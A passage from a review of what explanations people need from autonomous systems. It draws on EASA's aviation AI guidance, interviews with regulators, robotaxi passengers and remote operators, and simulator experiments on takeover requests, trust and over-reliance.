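A supervising driver may have even less time, because there is no takeover request to warn them of the danger. If the car starts a wrong manoeuvre 2 seconds before a collision, reading 8 words would take all of that time.

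### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, offer another way to decide what an explanation should contain. Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory based their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on this division. In the model, an interface supports perception by showing the machine's current goals, plans and actions. It supports understanding by giving the reasoning and constraints behind them, and anticipation by giving the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

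In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations for XAI Systems*, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah (2022) apply the same division to explanations of AI: what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in different circumstances. They propose using people's goals to work out what information they need, then testing whether an explanation has supplied it. For example, a researcher could pause a simulated shift and ask the operator what the taxi detected, why it stopped and whether it would stop again under the next tree. Sanneman and Shah also tell designers to consider workload, since every explanation takes effort to absorb.

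These frameworks complicate the advice to give a supervising driver little causal information. Seeing that the car has marked an object ahead may be enough for a driver to handle that one event well, but a driver who also understands that the car mistakes shadows for people can expect more needless braking along a tree-lined road. Timing can reconcile the frameworks with the advice, since the driver needs to know about the object during the event and about the general pattern before or after it. Sorting information this way doesn't show that people perform better when they receive all three kinds, which researchers have tested separately in controlled experiments.

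### Explanation duties in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, ties explanations to levels of AI in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024. It defines explainability partly by "the appropriate level of detail" and "appropriate timing", so an accurate explanation that arrives too late does not meet the definition. EASA's levels run from 1 to 3 and do not match SAE's levels for cars:

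| EASA level | Role of the AI system | EASA's example | Explanation for the person operating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what the human perceives | Improved display of nearby air traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B | Helps the human choose | Suggests the best airport for a diversion | Enough to use the suggestion in a decision |
| 2A | Carries out preset tasks under human oversight | Configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on its decisions and actions, with explanations that help the person cooperate |
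| 2B | Works with the human towards a shared goal | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a course of action |
| 3A | Acts alone, but a human can override it | One person on the ground manages several drones | Enough to override it when needed |
| 3B | Acts without any end user | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

Issue 02 gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2; its entries for Level 3 are expectations. EASA lists 19 explainability objectives for companies applying for approval. The first nine mainly concern engineers, certifiers and investigators, and the other ten concern the people who operate the system.

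EASA wants companies to vary the detail in explanations for operators according to the task, the situation and the operator's expertise. Explanations should be concise when time is critical and can be more detailed when workload is low. Operators should also be able to request more detail. EASA notes that a long explanation takes effort to process, while a very short one may leave the operator without enough understanding.

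EASA's guidance on when to give explanations resembles the solution to the 10-second time budget. It uses the term "latent explainability" for what people learn in training and later use to interpret the system's behaviour. This knowledge takes up none of the 10 seconds. If a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should be told before it does so, because this changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, a real-time explanation may not help, and the system can give it afterwards.

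Companies must also design systems to report a confidence level and to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which the model's performance is guaranteed. They must train users to handle the resulting warnings, and provide information about unsafe conditions early enough for users to act. EASA does not assume that explanations will increase trust, since a message that the system is malfunctioning should make the user trust it less.

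Companies must record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. The records should show when communication or cooperation broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at the workstation. EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to need explanations at every AI level, with the depth of the explanation requirements depending mainly on how critical the system is to safety.

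One of EASA's operator objectives requires companies to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA proposes ways to meet many of its objectives, but not this one. This matters because a pilot cannot check a plausible but false explanation during an emergency. Delseny and colleagues had already noted the lack of concrete methods for showing that an explanation of a machine-learning model is correct.

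### Level 3 and the rules still to come

EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the document's opening chapters, EASA describes two forms of oversight for this level. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in the person's place. According to the essay, EASA also still separates explanations for operators from those for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

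A remote operator needs more information from an alert than a pilot in the cockpit does. The pilot has been following the flight, but a person managing several drones may know almost nothing about the one that needs help. The alert therefore has to describe the situation before it can usefully give a reason. Several alerts may also arrive at once, since one thunderstorm can affect every drone in the area. The operator would then need to know which drone to deal with first.

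Under delegated oversight, the monitoring system could work with measurements during the flight, such as whether inputs are within their approved range, and would not need an explanation in words. But before approval, a certifier would need an additional explanation of when that system intervenes and what it can miss.

None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA's terms of reference for its rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. In November 2025 EASA proposed general standards for AI systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA still had to respond to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

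In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that explanations should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It also warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This question should be answered before anyone works on the wording of an explanation, because better messages may not help if, for example, one person cannot supervise ten drones in a storm.

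The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the direction of the rules. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it wants humans to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. On this view, better explanations of an AI's decisions would not justify removing the pilot's authority.

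EASA told Halldale that its proposal bars safety-related systems from learning continuously in service. Companies would have to train updated models offline and introduce them through a controlled process. This also helps keep explanations current, because if a model could change itself between flights, the explanation a certifier approved might no longer describe it.

### From every prescription to a weekly sample

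A reviewer's role can change as a service loosens its oversight of an AI system. In a hypothetical example, a clinic lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

In the first 100 cases, the physician has to decide whether the treatment is right for the patient. This requires the relevant facts about the patient, the reason for the choice and perhaps the alternatives. In cases 101 to 500, the patient may already be using the treatment when the physician sees the decision. The physician then has to decide whether to contact the patient, and so also needs to know what has happened since the prescription.

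Once weekly sampling begins, the reviewer mainly needs to judge whether the system's decisions are acceptable overall. A clear explanation of one prescription does little to help with this. The reviewer needs to know how many prescriptions the system issued, how the sample was chosen and whether the errors have a common cause.

Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and the reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen prescriptions each week. The reviewer has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of finding at least one mistake in a given week. If a sample of 20 contains no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Using the system's recorded reasons or confidence scores to pick out unusual cases might reveal more mistakes, but the reviewer would still need a random sample to estimate how common they are.

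If the reviewer finds a mistake, the next step is to identify every other patient whose prescription rested on the same faulty reason. This is the problem of scope that Delseny and colleagues describe for full autonomy. The physician may read fewer explanations as oversight loosens, but the system still has to keep usable records for every patient whose case the physician does not see.

Once no physician approves the prescription in advance, the patient depends more on the service to explain how to use the treatment, when to stop and whom to contact about a bad reaction. The service may therefore need to explain more to the patient even as it explains less to the physician.

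### Fewer explanations or different ones

People can need more explanation as machines become more autonomous, even though they have fewer decisions to make. In EASA's classification, the need begins at Level 1B and grows at Level 2, where the system acts and the user must keep track of it. EASA reasons that users become less aware of the logic behind a system's actions as they give it more authority, and that explanations have to make up for some of that loss. Level 3B has no operator, so explanations for that group are no longer needed.

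Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) review research on driving in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* and find that the purpose of transparency changes with the level of autonomy. In partly autonomous cars, transparency is necessary when the car has to hand control to the driver. At SAE's Level 5, where the car can handle all traffic situations, they suggest that transparency may not be critical to safety and may serve mainly to increase trust and comfort. They still expect cars at every level to communicate their decisions, reasons and plans in good time. They also connect transparency with accountability, because people who judge a car's actions need the relevant information.

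Their account of Level 5 works well for driving decisions, but passengers make other decisions that affect their own safety. If a driverless car stops on a motorway, a passenger who gets out could be killed. A message such as "Stay inside; help is coming" may then be critical to safety, even though the passenger has no control over the car. Without a driver, there may also be nobody on board who can reassure a child or notice that someone is hurt.

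These cases better fit the claim that higher autonomy calls for different explanations for different people. However, under EASA's approach, the explanations that engineers, certifiers and investigators need depend more on how dangerous a failure would be than on the level of autonomy. A fully autonomous cleaning robot in an empty airport hall might need less scrutiny than software that only advises a pilot during landing. The level of autonomy mainly determines what the people using or overseeing a system need while it operates.

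Removing a human supervisor removes a chance to catch mistakes as they happen, so the certifier needs stronger grounds for believing that dangerous mistakes will be rare and that the system can reach a safe state after one. An explanation of how a driverless taxi recognises pedestrians can help the certifier decide what to test, but only testing can show how often it fails to recognise them correctly.

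## Interviews and surveys of stakeholders

The frameworks are based mostly on what experts believe other people need. Several research groups have asked those people directly, and the answers depend a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

### Scenarios and stories

Nuclear sites are a good place to study what explanations people need, because a robot there has to satisfy both the workers who use it and a cautious regulator. For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) presented 16 stakeholders from the industry with scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, which Taylor co-wrote, treats the interviews as a first step towards requirements for a robot that can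 answer "Why did you do that?" and "Why can't you do this?".

According to Gyevnar (2025), studies of stakeholders commonly find that people prefer explanations resembling human reasoning. Such explanations can leave out information that matters for safety. For example, if a robot turns back because a radiation reading crossed a threshold, an operator might prefer to be told "It looked dangerous ahead" because it sounds more human. But that explanation omits the reading, which the operator would need to check for a faulty sensor.

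Scenarios help because people find it hard to list their needs in the abstract. An operator might well say "everything" when asked what a robot should explain. But if the interviewer describes a robot that has stopped at a doorway with 20 minutes of the shift left, the same operator may realise that the urgent question is whether it can safely stay there overnight.

*An Abstract Architecture* describes two other methods. In the first, researchers use vignettes (short stories) to raise ethical requirements indirectly. This reduces social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. Few supervisors would tell an interviewer that they skip safety messages when they are tired, but they might say that a supervisor in a story would. The second method is participatory design, in which future users help to shape the system. In one project to design a therapy robot,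 participants accepted the robot more readily afterwards than before, although people may also like a design simply because they worked on it.

### Requests from six regulatory and assurance bodies

In September 2024 CRADLE, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, held a workshop on autonomous inspection robots. Six British bodies sent speakers: the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) pools the answers by theme to keep the bodies anonymous, so readers cannot tell which body made which request.

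The speakers discussed what makes such robots hard to assure and what evidence they would expect. For transparency, they wanted users to be able to understand how the AI makes decisions and what role the core autonomous component plays. They also wanted documents describing how the robot makes decisions, clear statements of its assumptions and limitations, and a way for users to challenge harmful or risky decisions.

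Respondents expected guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed, along with measures against foreseeable misuse. They said interfaces should give operators "sufficient information", but it is not clear from the pooled answers how much is sufficient.

Their requests for the safety case were more specific:

- Developers should start it early in the design, with a systematic analysis of hazards.
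- It should state what it assumes about the robot's capabilities and surroundings.
- It should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation.
- The amount of evidence should be in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function.
- Tests should show that the AI and the safety systems are independent of each other.

Breakout groups then considered how a safety case for an autonomous robot should differ from one for a machine with a human operator. They worked through examples on railways, in a nuclear facility, under water and in the air. The nuclear group wanted safety claims limited to the system's autonomous parts, an account of how the robot handles failures without a human, and hardware that can compensate for software errors.

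The participants wanted general information about the system before approval, which fits the frameworks. But explanations are a small part of their list, which is mostly testing, hazard analysis and independent protection. They also wanted operators to be able to intervene and safety mechanisms to work without human oversight. One robot may need both. The underwater robot in the workshop's example surfaces by itself if its battery runs low, but someone on the pier may still have to call it back if a boat arrives.

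### Passengers in driverless taxis

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had recently ridden in driverless taxis in China. The interviews averaged about 55 minutes and covered hailing the taxi, boarding, travelling and getting out. Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries.

One passenger saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and did not know what it meant. Another passenger's driverless taxi met a second one at a turn, and both stood still for perhaps 10 or 20 minutes. The screen kept showing that there was a car ahead. That was why the taxi had stopped, but the passenger could already see the other car. A more useful message would have told the passenger whether anyone was dealing with the problem and how long it might take.

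Many complaints about transparency concerned the taxi service rather than driving decisions. Passengers wanted to know how long they would wait for a taxi, how far away the nearest one was and how the company set its fares. A company could therefore improve its transparency scores by publishing a price list, although the frameworks barely cover these topics.

The diaries added detail that the interviews lacked. During one ride, the taxi drove so slowly that the researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but could not see an emergency button. The researcher eventually found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained the incident, then or later. Deng and He then inspected the safety information in several taxis and found a video with instructions to press an emergency door-release button, but a sign on the door with instructions to pull the handle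 twice.

In that ride, having a way to stop the car was more urgent than knowing why it was slow. This agrees with the idea that an explanation should start with what the recipient can change. It also suggests that passengers need some information before the trip, since a frightened person will find it hard to learn where the button is.

Interviews can also miss explanations that people need, because a person with a mistaken mental model is unlikely to ask for the explanation that would correct it. One passenger, for example, wrongly said that the camera in the cabin was only for calls and recorded nothing.

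How much people want an explanation also depends on the event. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues, in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies need explaining, and were less likely to say so of ordinary driving. People also have the least time to read an explanation during near-crashes and emergencies.

### Remote operators and air traffic controllers

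Remote operators join a situation without knowing what led up to it. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, to rate 57 kinds of information for an operator's screen as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Five experts considered remote driving, in which the operator steers the vehicle, and four considered remote assistance, in which the operator gives it higher-level guidance, such as points to drive through.

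| Average score out of 2 | Taking over | Operating | Handing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, remote driving | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Explanation, remote assistance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence score, remote driving | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Confidence score, remote assistance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Camera video, both | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The remote-driving scores support the analyses that link explanations to handovers. The experts valued an explanation during a handover of control, but much less during steering. The low scores for remote assistance are more surprising, since an operator advising a stuck taxi would presumably want to know why it is stuck. The scores may be low partly because Wolf and Diermeyer asked only about information that stays on the screen permanently, and excluded brief warnings. An expert who rejected a permanent display of reasons could still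 want a one-sentence explanation when the taxi requests help.

The groups were also very small. An average of 0.50 from four people is a total of two points, so two experts may have found explanations nice to have, or one may have found them necessary and the other three irrelevant. Wolf and Diermeyer add that the remote-driving group may have included more people from passenger transport.

They then built a prototype screen for remote assistance and tested it with 36 people, mostly young men, who also rated the information on it. The screen included only items that had averaged at least 1, which left out explanations, so the 36 could not rate them. In this way, a need that a few experts overlook early in a design process can also be missed in later stages.

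Tener and Lanir's earlier research on remote driving, which drew on observations and interviews, supported explanations more strongly. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to control vehicles remotely at roadworks, takes three requirements from it: emphasising the reason for the takeover, describing the road context, and offering the AI's suggestions for what to do. These are close to what Delseny and colleagues thought a person needs in a handover.

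Air traffic controllers' need for explanations depends on what they are trying to do. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, considers 11 operational goals of controllers when an AI system advises them on keeping aircraft apart. It finds a clear need for explanations when controllers have to document a decision and the reasons for it, for later reference or a report. Controllers are less likely to seek an explanation when the advice matches their own solution.

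Most frameworks assume that operators need explanations immediately and that the record is for investigators. The controllers' answers suggest that operators want the record too, perhaps because they may have to account for the decision themselves. Their lack of interest in explanations when the AI agrees with them is understandable but risky. If both have overlooked the same aircraft, their agreement removes the controller's reason to look at the explanation that might have revealed the mistake.

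### How much autonomy drivers want

In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) surveyed drivers about how much autonomy they prefer in automotive agents, the assistants built into cars. The survey did not measure what drivers want explained.

A workshop with six experts first produced five levels, which are unrelated to SAE's. At Level 0 the user performs the task alone, and at Level 1 the system makes suggestions. At Level 2 the system acts once the user approves, at Level 3 it acts unless the user vetoes the action, and at Level 4 it simply acts. In an online survey, 126 licensed drivers, most living in Germany, chose their preferred levels for 14 functions and rated each function on 12 characteristics.

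Most functions averaged between Levels 1 and 2. People were happiest to leave weather updates to the car (2.77) and least happy to let it start a film (0.53). Overtaking the vehicle ahead averaged 1.48. The characteristics varied with the preferred level as follows:

| Average rating as the preferred level rises | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily | Safety risk, social risk (such as embarrassment), threat to privacy |
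| Rises steadily | Increased safety, "magicality" (a pleasant surprise beyond what the user expected) |
| Tends to rise, with exceptions | Urgency, repetitiveness |
| Highest at middle levels | Need for trust, complexity, relevance |
| No clear pattern | Time consumption, dependence on the situation |

People wanted to keep control when an action might harm or embarrass them, and were more willing to give it up when the action might make them safer. The pattern is weak for any one person. Machine-learning models that Zepf and colleagues trained on the ratings predicted people's choices only slightly better than a rule that always picks every level.

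The survey also deliberately omitted scenarios, so respondents had to decide about overtaking without knowing whether the road was empty or the car was approaching a blind bend. Someone who chooses Level 2 for overtaking will need some information before approving the manoeuvre, but designers cannot learn from the survey whether that should be the gap in the traffic, the car's reason for overtaking or its confidence.

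### People whom researchers have seldom asked

Accident investigators appear to be the least studied group, though every framework lists them. Some of the bodies at the Manchester workshop both regulate and investigate accidents, but the organisers asked about evidence for a safety case, not evidence after a crash. Insurers and judges are also largely missing from these studies.

Deng and He interviewed a narrow group of passengers. All 18 were between 19 and 29, and 16 had used the same company's taxis. An older passenger who cannot hear the speaker, or a blind passenger who cannot read "sensor lost", may need the same facts in another form. A van driver who hits a driverless taxi may want to know whether it is about to move again, but researchers will not learn this by interviewing only the taxi's customers.

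### Asking for more than one can use

Interviewees can easily ask for more information, so the lists of requirements grow long. Graf and Hussmann, whose work Wolf and Diermeyer review, collected 80 requirements for remote operation and reduced them to 20. Wolf and Diermeyer cut their own list from 57 items to 29, and four of the 36 people who tried the resulting screen still complained that it held too much. If an operator glanced at each of the 29 items for half a second, it would take more than 14 seconds to see them all, and in an emergency the video and one sentence might be more useful.

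Experience also changes what people ask for. The 36 participants rated an indicator of open doors higher than the experts did (1.50 on average, against 1.00), but rated sound from outside the vehicle lower (0.64, against 1.50). Wolf and Diermeyer suggest that the participants had no use for sound because their task consisted of clicking on photographs. People judge information by the task in front of them, so a simplified task can lead them to underrate something important.

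People's preferences also may not show why they like an explanation. *An Abstract Architecture* cites only two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, as evidence that people prefer explanations that refer to a goal. The researchers who ran the larger study suggested that participants might have liked those explanations simply because they were longer and more detailed. An operator who has only seconds to act may be worse off with the longer version, even if they prefer it in an interview.

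## Controlled experiments on human performance

The explanation that drivers like best is not always the one they drive best with. Controlled experiments can reveal the difference.

Researchers mainly measure four outcomes: performance (what people do, such as how soon they take the wheel and whether they crash), situation awareness (what they know about the scene), workload (mental effort and strain), and trust. They usually measure the last two with questionnaires. The four outcomes can change in different directions. A driver might trust a car more after hearing an explanation but react later, so a rise in trust is not evidence of greater safety.

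Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d* or *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### What the car is doing, and why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker appeared, which is a very limited form of supervised autonomy. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing. Koo and colleagues call the car's action the "how", though many later researchers call it the "what".

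The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, missed traffic lights, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the road-edge count differed between the groups. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason (*d* of about 1.3). Among students who did not hear what the car was doing, the reason made no difference, so the experiment doesn't show that hearing a reason alone makes people drive more safely than hearing nothing. With six independent measures, chance would produce at least one difference this unlikely in about 6% of experiments.

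Students felt best when they heard only the reason. Those who heard the combined message drove most safely but were more anxious, perhaps because they had to take in two things at once. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which was still their job. The researchers did not test this idea separately.

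More recent work also supports giving reasons. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding* (Dixon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studied cars that block the driver's inputs or take control away, for instance in immediate danger. In a simulator, 46 people read different text messages after such interventions. Messages that gave the reason led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than messages about who had control. But people's opinion of the car depended mainly on the driving scenario and only slightly on the wording. The study does not replicate the road-edge result, because the message came after the intervention and "how" meant something different.

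Explanations can also teach people to drive. Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reprints a 2024 experiment with an AI driving coach that gave spoken and visual explanations. In a later summary, Kaufman and co-workers said that telling learners both what to do and why helped them learn more, but that too much information overwhelmed them. Learners can wait until the next lap to use an explanation, unlike a driver whose car is already braking.

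### Before or after the manoeuvre

A passenger in a fully autonomous car has no driving to do, so experiments at this level mostly measure attitudes. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people took four simulated drives of 6 to 8 minutes in a Level 4 car. In one drive, the car explained each unexpected action 7 seconds in advance ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). In another, it explained within a second afterwards ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). In a third, it gave no explanations, and in the fourth, it explained its plan and asked for permission.

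People gave the highest trust ratings when the car explained its actions in advance. After setting aside differences between people, the condition accounted for about 13% of the remaining variation in trust ratings. However, average trust across the two drives where the car gave explanations before or after acting was not significantly higher than in the silent drive. Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly either. Du and colleagues calculated that with 32 people they had a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so explanations probably did not have a large effect on workload or anxiety in these drives.

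The timing result has a weakness, because each condition had its own three events. The car that explained in advance slowed for an oversized vehicle, while the car that explained afterwards changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly. Passengers might trust a car less after an abrupt event regardless of when it explains itself. A stronger test would rotate the same events through all the conditions.

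Earlier studies used different tasks but fit the same pattern. Du and colleagues list three in which the car explained itself in advance, and all three found some improvement in trust, acceptance or preference. In a fourth study, Körber and colleagues (2018) explained takeover requests afterwards and found no rise in trust, although people felt they understood the system better. The researchers did not check whether that understanding was correct.

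### Takeover requests with and without reasons

Under autonomy with handover, the newer experiments suggest that the main benefit of telling people why they need to take over is smoother driving rather than an earlier takeover.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator study of 64 people, compares a basic interface with an explanatory one in a Level 3 car. The explanatory interface did not significantly speed up planned or unplanned takeovers. But drivers steered more steadily with it, with 58% less variation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed. Trust and perceived safety also rose (*d* above 1.4). The dataset's description suggests that the interface may have helped people trust the car appropriately. Higher trust scores cannot show this, because trust is appropriate only if it matches how well the car drives.

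*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which no single request worked best throughout the takeover. When a request combined visual signals and vibration, a simple alert produced the fastest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres. Adding information slowed the first reaction but led to the gentlest manoeuvres. Vibration patterns meant to tell drivers what to do led to much longer takeover times without a visual display to help drivers interpret them.

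A slower first reaction is not always worse, because drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to react. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite a review of 25 studies in which drivers took about 3 seconds on average to react to urgent requests, and other research in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control. A driver who starts half a second later but knows what to look for may do better over the rest of that time, though the half-second matters more if the car is 2 seconds from a collision.

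Wiehr and colleagues asked 23 people to play a tablet game in a simulated car until the car handed over control before a construction zone. The car gave a beep alone, an advance notice, an explanation, or both. Participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone. One of the explanations, about an erratic driver ahead who might be "ill or drunk", has 35 words in its English translation. At 2.5 words a second, it would last 14 seconds, which is nearly all of the 15 seconds before the critical situation in the condition without advance notice. Starting the explanation 15 seconds earlier avoids this problem only if the car can predict the handover that far ahead.

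Short messages may work better if they name something the driver can look for. In a study by Wright and colleagues, drivers were more likely to avoid a crash when told "crosswalk ahead" than when told "take over control" or the longer "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) tested eight displays and a baseline on 225 people online. Abstract information improved people's ratings but not their measured situation awareness, so those displays would have seemed successful if people had only been interviewed or surveyed about their satisfaction.

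### Adding reasons and predictions for supervisors

Researchers can test the transparency model by Chen and colleagues by adding plans, reasons and predicted outcomes to a display one at a time.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with the reasoning, predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. The agent's best plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Performance, trust and ratings of usability rose as the display showed more, while workload and response times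 did not increase.

This ten-year-old experiment provides some of the best evidence for giving supervisors more information. But in the same year, Stowers and colleagues found that adding uncertainty information lowered usability ratings. An operator can act on "the drone will probably run out of fuel before it returns", but may not know what to do with "confidence: 72%".

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They varied how much the system revealed and how complex the traffic was. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The navigators interpreted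 traffic situations but did not have to steer a ship away from danger.

The dissertation also includes a systematic review of 17 experiments, published in 2024. Van de Merwe and co-authors found that transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. Other reviews and meta-analyses also link transparency with more accurate use of automation. The evidence for supervisors is therefore more consistent than the evidence for drivers. Part of the reason may be that an operator comparing two plans has time to read a sentence, while a driver taking over control does not.

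In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022), 340 people watched driving videos online that showed six unexpected situations. Some received no explanation, while others were told what the car perceived, what it perceived and what this meant, or both of these and what might happen next. Trust and workload were both highest with the middle level of explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people were working harder to interpret what they saw. A display that requires some thought could therefore help a supervisor with time to spare but hinder a driver who has to act quickly.

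### When the explanation is wrong

All of these experiments used explanations that were supposed to be true, whereas *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) deliberately introduced errors into them. In the study, 232 people in the United States watched simulated driving videos, each 10 to 30 seconds long, of an autonomous car dealing with pedestrians, erratic drivers and other hazards. Each person saw nine situations in three versions that differed only in the explanation.

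If the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the version with a wrong reason, "a cyclist" replaced "a pedestrian." In the version with a wrong action and a wrong reason, the car announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
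| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People were understandably less satisfied with false explanations. More surprisingly, they also lost confidence in the driving, which had not changed. Their confidence fell by about another half-point when the announced action would have caused an accident. People may reasonably suspect that a car that misdescribes the road has also misperceived it. But if only the program that writes the messages is faulty, a driver could take over from a car that is driving well and make the situation more dangerous.

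The effect might be smaller outside the experiment. Participants saw accurate and inaccurate versions of the same situation, which made the errors easier to notice. They also never had to act on the stated preferences in the last row of the table.

The errors were also visible to anyone watching the road. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with a study by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believed the system despite them. The two results are compatible, because people who notice a false explanation may stop relying on a working system, while people who miss one may keep relying on a failing system. The driverless taxi's message "Slowing for traffic ahead" might alarm a passenger who can see an empty road and reassure an operator who hasn't yet opened the video.

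### Over-reliance and attempts to reduce it

Over-reliance means accepting what a system does or recommends when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the system more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and an overall score can hide this trade-off.

Suppose an agent recommends 80 plans, of which 50 are good and 30 are bad, the same proportions as in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. A persuasive explanation makes the operator 10 percentage points more likely to accept any plan, good or bad:

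| Invented example | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted, out of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Bad plans accepted, out of 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Correct decisions, out of 80 | 55 | 57 |

An explanation can lead an operator to make more correct decisions overall without getting better at telling good plans from bad ones. If accepting a bad plan can sink a ship while rejecting a good one causes a ten-minute delay, the explanation has made things worse. Researchers studying reliance therefore need to include some wrong advice and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Kaufman and colleagues report that, in existing research, explanations have reduced over-reliance in some cases and increased it in others.

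Drivers can also rely too much on takeover requests, which could fail to come. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations could prepare people for a missing request.

Forty-five people aged 22 to 28 with no experience of automated driving took part. All read a manual stating that the simulated car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or visibility under 40 metres. They then completed 13 drives, 8 of which included a takeover request 10 seconds before the car reached a limit. Many drives combined fog with a curve, so participants had to work out which one was the problem.

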